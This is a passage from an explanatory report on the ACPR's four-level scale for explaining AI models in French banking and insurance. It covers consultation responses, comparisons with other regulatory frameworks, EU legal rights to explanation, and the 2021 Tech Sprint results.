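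Both tests are difficult for a supervisor that deals with many firms. Banks store their data in different formats, and some models classify transactions as low, medium or high risk while others produce a numerical score. A challenger model is also expensive. Dupont and colleagues estimate that a bank's credit model typically takes dozens of employees several years to build.

Several respondents accepted benchmark data for internal audits but objected to it in external ones, because the supervisor might have more data, covering a longer period, and would then be judging the bank's model against information the bank never had. They thought the supervisor should ask whether the bank had made the best use of its own data. One respondent considered challenger models unrealistic, because a model that an auditor builds quickly is unlikely to outperform one that a bank has spent months developing,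 and the auditor learns little if it does worse. Some thought it would be simpler to check the model's results against those expected under the regulations.

Another respondent asked whether the supervisor would have to explain its own challenger model if that model found suspicious payments the bank had missed. It probably would, at least where the payments can't be checked against a list, because a disagreement between two models doesn't show which is right.

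In November 2020, after the consultation had closed, Dupont proposed a toolbox for the supervisor that still included the two disputed tests, benchmark data and challenger models. It also included standard documentation, code analysis and explanatory methods, so the supervisor wouldn't have to depend on those two tests.

### Disagreements over the assignments

Respondents broadly agreed that the recipient and the risk should determine the level. One also wanted firms to consider how widely they use a model, for instance the share of a bank's total lending it covers. Few proposed changes to the table.

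The first proposed change was to raise the explanation to level 2 for customers who receive a compensation offer. A customer who is unhappy with the amount may want to know why the insurer offered it. The case for this change is strong, because the table itself lists dissatisfaction as the risk, and a description of what the algorithm does is unlikely to satisfy someone who thinks she has received too little. One respondent suggested level 2 or 3 as the default for all consumers. Dupont's November slides still showed level 1 for customers who receive a compensation offer.

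In her August 2020 critique for Télécom Paris, Astrid Bertrand also thought that the ACPR underestimated what customers need. She summarised the scheme as level 1 for consumers, levels 2 to 3 for internal control and level 4 for auditors, but this only partly matches the table. Customers who request a quote get level 2, auditors get level 3 wherever they appear, and only the team that validates solvency models gets level 4. Her criticism therefore applies to the compensation row but not to customers in general, and her summary overstates the demands on auditors.

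Respondents also wanted a higher level of explanation for the analysts who review asset-freezing alerts. They argued that these analysts need level 3 explanations, which cover individual alerts, so that they can learn when to trust the model and concentrate on the variables it highlights. One recommended level 4 because of the risks of non-compliance and discrimination. The analyst in the workshop could do without level 3 explanations, but they might help her work faster or notice when the network is going wrong. Level 4 would give her the code, which wouldn't help her compare a name with a list. The ACPR (2025) told a fintech forum in October 2025 that analysts' tools still had room for improvement.

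For internal models, respondents suggested limiting explanation level 4 to the teams that validate the scores banks use to calculate their regulatory capital. Other credit scores, and models that only direct cases to the right staff, wouldn't need it. Respondents recommended level 3 for continuous monitoring of internal models, a task the table leaves out.

The respondent who recommended level 4 for alert analysts also pointed out that the asset-freezing rows did not list the bank's customers, Tracfin or the CNIL (the French data protection authority) as recipients. Bertrand also noted that the CNIL might want to check whether a bank's algorithm discriminates. When a false match delays a customer's payment, she has an obvious interest in knowing why, but the workshop bank had no duty to explain its network's decision to her.

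Bertrand would also have liked bolder examples than the two anti-money-laundering workshops, such as AI that detects new criminal patterns. A respondent who specialised in financial crime made a similar request and mentioned methods that analyse networks of transactions. Analysts would probably need more explanation in such cases, because they would have no sanctions list or familiar pattern to compare the result with.

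Several respondents noted that all the examples used tabular data. Many firms also apply AI to text and images, for example in chatbots, document processing or the analysis of customers' emails. Respondents thought that explanations of language models were often of limited use and that firms should check the results instead, if necessary by having staff repeat some of the work. Dupont replied that the 2020 paper had focused on critical business processes and the ACPR would include language processing in its future studies.

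## Comparison with other frameworks, the law and the ACPR's later position

Like Dupont and colleagues, researchers and regulators elsewhere tailored the explanation to its recipient, but most didn't use a numbered scale.

Three months before the ACPR's paper appeared, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues at Télécom Paris published *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), which proposed a method for finding the "right" level of explanation in each context. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute sorted explanations by type in *Explaining decisions made with AI*. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for NIST, the US standards institute, listed the properties that an explainable system should have.

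Financial supervisors returned to the subject in 2025. In July, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) published a paper on supervising AI. In September, the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), part of the Bank for International Settlements, published *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), which summarised the IAIS's advice and added further proposals.

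| Framework | What it grades or sorts | For whom | What calls for more explanation | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dupont and colleagues | Depth of an explanation, on four levels | Customers, staff, internal control, auditors, boards | The recipient and the risk | No, a discussion document |
| Beaudouin and colleagues | Form and detail of local and global explanations | Users, regulators, citizens | Benefits that exceed the costs | No, academic research |
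| ICO and Turing Institute | Six types of explanation | Mainly people affected by a decision | The sector, the use and the impact on the person | No, good practice |
| Phillips and colleagues | Four properties, without grades | The system's intended users | The audience and its purpose | No, a proposal |
| IAIS | Depth, without numbers | Policyholders, auditors, supervisors | Effects on consumers or solvency, legal duties | No, guidance for supervisors |
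| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | How explainable a model must be | Managers, consumers, supervisors | A critical use and a complex model | No, the authors' own views |

The IAIS comes closest to the ACPR. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it wants auditors and supervisors to receive fuller technical information than policyholders. It also covers insurers that can't reach the desired depth of explanation, a case the ACPR's scale leaves out. They should consider a simpler model or compensate with measures such as human oversight.

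### Cost as a reason to explain less

Under the method of Beaudouin and colleagues, a firm first identifies the audience, the setting, the harm the system could cause and the applicable law. It then examines the available technical tools. Finally, it chooses its local and global explanations, taking into account seven kinds of cost. An explanation is worthwhile for society only if its total benefits exceed its costs. A detailed account of a serious accident probably passes this test because it could help prevent another, while one of why Netflix recommended a series probably doesn't.

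Dupont and colleagues' scheme raises the explanation level when the risk is higher, but it has no cost test that could lower the level. Such a test would have helped the respondents who feared excessive demands at level 4, since a bank could have stopped reviewing software libraries once it was unlikely to find errors worth the expense.

The test is hard to apply, though. Beaudouin and colleagues acknowledge that many of the costs are difficult to quantify, and the benefit of preventing a wrongful refusal is no easier to measure. The bank also pays for the explanation, while the applicant suffers if she doesn't get one, so a bank that did the calculation on its own would have an incentive to choose a low level of explanation. Beaudouin and colleagues therefore think regulation is necessary to make firms explain enough.

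### Types and properties instead of levels

The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* describes six types of explanation, which cover the reasons for a decision, the people responsible, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the impact on people. Each type has one part about how the organisation designed and runs the system and another about the particular result.

If the missed payment on the refused loan applicant's file belonged to someone with the same name, a level 2 explanation based on her debt ratio wouldn't reveal the mistake. A data explanation could, because the bank would tell her what information it had used and where it came from. With a responsibility explanation, she would know whom to ask for a human review. She might need both, and neither is a deeper version of the other.

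The ACPR's scale addresses how much detail the bank owes her, which the types alone don't settle. The ICO's *Explaining AI in practice* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code. The ICO put the guidance under review after a new data law came into force in June 2025.

Phillips and colleagues expect an explainable system to have all four of their properties, rather than asking organisations to choose among them. The system should give reasons, its intended users should understand those reasons, and the reasons should accurately reflect how the system works. The fourth property, which they call knowledge limits, is that the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended and when it is confident enough in its answer. For example, a bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it can't find a bird.

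None of the four explanation levels covers a system's knowledge limits. In the loan example, a system designed to detect those limits would have sent applications with a blank job question to staff instead of filling in a zero.

Supervisors may also want information that has little to do with the model. For *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of three Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. They presented the interviewees with ten types of information, including who was accountable for the system and how the firm trained the people who explain it. The supervisors considered all ten relevant to consumer credit, credit risk and money laundering, while the banks generally chose fewer. Kuiper and colleagues suggested separating the explainability of a model from that of the wider system around it.

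The banks also disagreed with each other. For money laundering, one bank thought supervisors needed only four of the ten types, while another chose nine and considered the tenth partly relevant. Only one or two banks answered for each use, so the study can't show how common either view was. But it suggests that a bank and its supervisor could agree on explanation level 3 and still expect different documents.

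### Models that resist explanation

Explanation level 3 relies heavily on post-hoc methods, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list several reasons to distrust them. The ACPR's paper and consultation had already raised two of these reasons, warning that explanations can misrepresent the model and that a small change in the data can change them drastically. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also note that an explanation may not hold for a wider population, and that there is no generally accepted measure of whether it is correct or complete. They suggest that firms may need several methods for complex models. Using several would expose some errors, but if two methods disagreed, the firm would have no agreed way to decide between them.

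Large language models are even harder to explain. They have billions of parameters and generate each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A bank that buys such a model usually doesn't know what data the developer trained it on, and can't carry out the review of code and data that explanation level 4 requires.

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that this text doesn't necessarily reflect how the model reached its conclusion. One of the ACPR's methods for reaching explanation level 2, training a model to produce its own justifications, has the same problem.

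The difficulties increase when language models act as agents, which use other software and carry out several steps of a task. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) distinguishes four degrees of autonomy, from assisting staff to acting without approval. A bank needs much more evidence of what a credit agent did if the agent can refuse a loan than if it only summarises the file for a person to decide. Han defines the "Verifiability Gap" as the verification the agent's authority requires minus the verification the bank's records allow, or zero if the records are sufficient.

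Han treats explaining a decision and reproducing it as separate ways to verify it. A bank may have a faithful explanation of a mortgage refusal but no longer have the system that made the decision. Or it may be able to rerun a money-laundering check perfectly without knowing why the system raised an alert. An explanation that satisfies an inspector may not satisfy the refused applicant, so Han does not claim that a single measure can rank explanations for all readers.

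This supports the respondents who questioned whether the ACPR's levels should be ranked. Han's experiments also show that reproducing a system's results proves little. On real credit applications, a system of agents gave perfectly repeatable results after it could no longer distinguish between cases, just as a system that refused everyone would.

Respondents had also warned that changing a model can make old decisions impossible to reproduce. In one of Han's credit experiments, a routine model update moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, which was enough to turn a refusal into an approval. An auditor with only the new model couldn't reproduce the refusal. A bank can archive a model it trained itself, but a supplier can withdraw its model without the bank's consent.

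### Less explanation in return for safeguards

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors sometimes accept a model that falls short of their explainability standards, provided the shortfall is limited and the model performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. In return, the firm would test whether results remained stable, monitor them continuously and strengthen human oversight. It could also install automatic "circuit breakers" to stop the model in extreme conditions.

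They are more cautious about models that calculate regulatory capital. A supervisor could restrict complex models to certain exposures or apply a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. The ACPR's table instead assigns explanation level 4 to the team that validates an insurer's solvency model, and doesn't offer the option of accepting less explanation in return for such limits.

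The two approaches can also give different results for the same model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" to mean being able to explain why a model produced a result, so they consider a deep neural network hard to explain even if the bank has all its code. On the ACPR's scale, the bank could still reach explanation level 4.

Practitioners seem likely to welcome the exchange. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals, including developers, executives and regulators. The interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as prerequisites that transparency couldn't replace, although ease of understanding affected whether people trusted and used a system.

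Safeguards can replace some of what an explanation does for internal control. For example, stability tests may be better than a SHAP table for checking whether a model has become erratic. But a refused applicant still wouldn't know why the bank turned her down, so the case for replacing explanations with safeguards is much weaker when the recipient is a customer.

### What customers can demand by law

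Customers have some rights to an explanation whatever level a firm chooses. Beaudouin and colleagues describe the main one, which comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When an algorithm makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects and no person is meaningfully involved, the firm must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU Court of Justice clarified this phrase in its February 2025 ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal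 data would have changed the result.

The Court didn't use the ACPR's scale, but its ruling seems to require a level 2 explanation. A general description of the algorithm (level 1) wouldn't tell the customer how the company had used her data, and she wouldn't understand the full code (level 4). On this interpretation, the level 1 that the ACPR's table assigns to automatic compensation offers is too low, at least where an offer affects the customer significantly.

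The ruling also bears on the banks that wanted to keep the inputs to their credit scores secret. A company that relies on trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also lets people ask for an explanation when a firm bases a decision on a high-risk AI system and the decision significantly affects them. The firm must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply even if a member of staff makes the final decision. It doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

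Article 86 seems to combine explanation levels 1 and 2, since the firm has to explain both what the system was for and what mattered in the decision. This mapping is also an interpretation. The scale has no level for explaining how staff used the system's result, which the customer may also need to know.

In finance, according to Beau, the high-risk category mainly covers credit assessments of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance. None of the four uses in the ACPR's table falls into this category. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

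Courts elsewhere have sometimes given affected people far more information. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a Texas case about an algorithm that ranked teachers. The court found that teachers had to be able to replicate their scores to check for errors, and that they needed access to the equations and source code. This resembles explanation level 4. The case concerned a public employer with constitutional duties, so the ruling wouldn't apply directly to a bank. But someone who contests a decision can hire an expert, so the case casts doubt on the assumption that people without technical knowledge need only simple explanations.

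### The Tech Sprint

The ACPR held its Tech Sprint competition in June and July 2021. Four lenders, BPCE, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, Société Générale and Younited Crédit, supplied credit models (ACPR, 2021). The English version of Dupont's report, *ACPR Tech Sprint on the explainability of artificial intelligence* (2022), describes two sessions of about a dozen teams each. The teams queried nine models, and each team had five minutes to present its explanations to a jury.

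Explainability depended more on the number of input variables than on the type of model. Random forests were sometimes as hard to explain from outside as more complex models. With many related variables, the teams found it harder to choose what to include and to make the result understandable.

In one test, teams without access to the training data examined two random forests that differed only in that data. One had been trained on extra cases of borrowers who had defaulted without any earlier banking incident, so it gave past incidents less weight. No team identified the cause in the time available. An auditor at explanation level 4 could have compared the two datasets directly, which supports Dupont and colleagues' decision to require a review of the data at that level.

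The teams also disagreed about what to tell customers. Some favoured citing variables that a customer could change, such as the size of the loan. Others said the bank should tell the customer if age had contributed to a refusal. This is a problem for explanation level 2, because a counterfactual limited to changeable variables would leave out age even if it had strongly influenced the decision.

A few teams looked for an explanation between local and global. One grouped customers by the variables that had most influenced their results. People under 25 and people over 60 could end up in the same group because age mattered for both. Such a group shows how the model treats people, but it is harder to picture than a typical customer.

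The competition provides less evidence about whether explanations help an auditor find a bad model, because the ACPR had told the teams not to assess the models' accuracy or soundness, and few attempted the optional question about fairness. Dupont concluded that auditors would need a variety of methods. He reported that the Hub was working on how to audit AI, planned to include the actions of staff in the evaluation, and was preparing an experiment on automated advice for life insurance.

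### From four levels to an evaluation method

The scale remained in use for a time. The ACPR's *Bienvenue à l’atelier Intelligence Artificielle !* (2021), slides for a fintech forum held after the Tech Sprint, included the explanation levels, and Dupont restated them in January 2022.

In November 2025, Beau, by then the ACPR's designated chairman, still matched explanations to recipients but didn't mention the four levels. He wrote that everyday users should understand a system and its limits well enough to avoid both blind trust and general mistrust. In his view, controllers, and above all auditors, need more advanced technical and functional explanations, and customers must have a right to an explanation of the decision or offer they receive.

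This seems to go further than the 2020 table for some recipients. An analyst who reviews alerts and has to understand how a system works and where it fails probably needs more than explanation level 1, and so does a customer who wants to know the reasons for a compensation offer. Beau didn't make this comparison. Firms also disagree about how much to tell users. One Dutch bank in Kuiper and colleagues' study withheld details of its mortgage model from the staff who used it, to stop them from gaming the system.

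Beau cited the 2020 paper in a footnote, as one of the earlier publications in which the ACPR had offered "avenues for consideration". The ACPR still had to develop a full policy and a method for evaluating AI systems. He wanted the method to cover a system's governance, performance, robustness and cybersecurity, and named explainability and fairness as the newer difficulties. An internal task force was preparing this work, and he intended to develop practical methods with the financial sector, as the ACPR had done before.

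He also expected the ACPR to become the market surveillance authority for high-risk AI in finance, which would make it responsible for enforcing the AI Act there. Its inspectors already had one tool for testing models from outside, software called LUCIA. During an on-site inspection, they could use it to analyse large volumes of a bank's transactions and assess how well its anti-money-laundering models performed.
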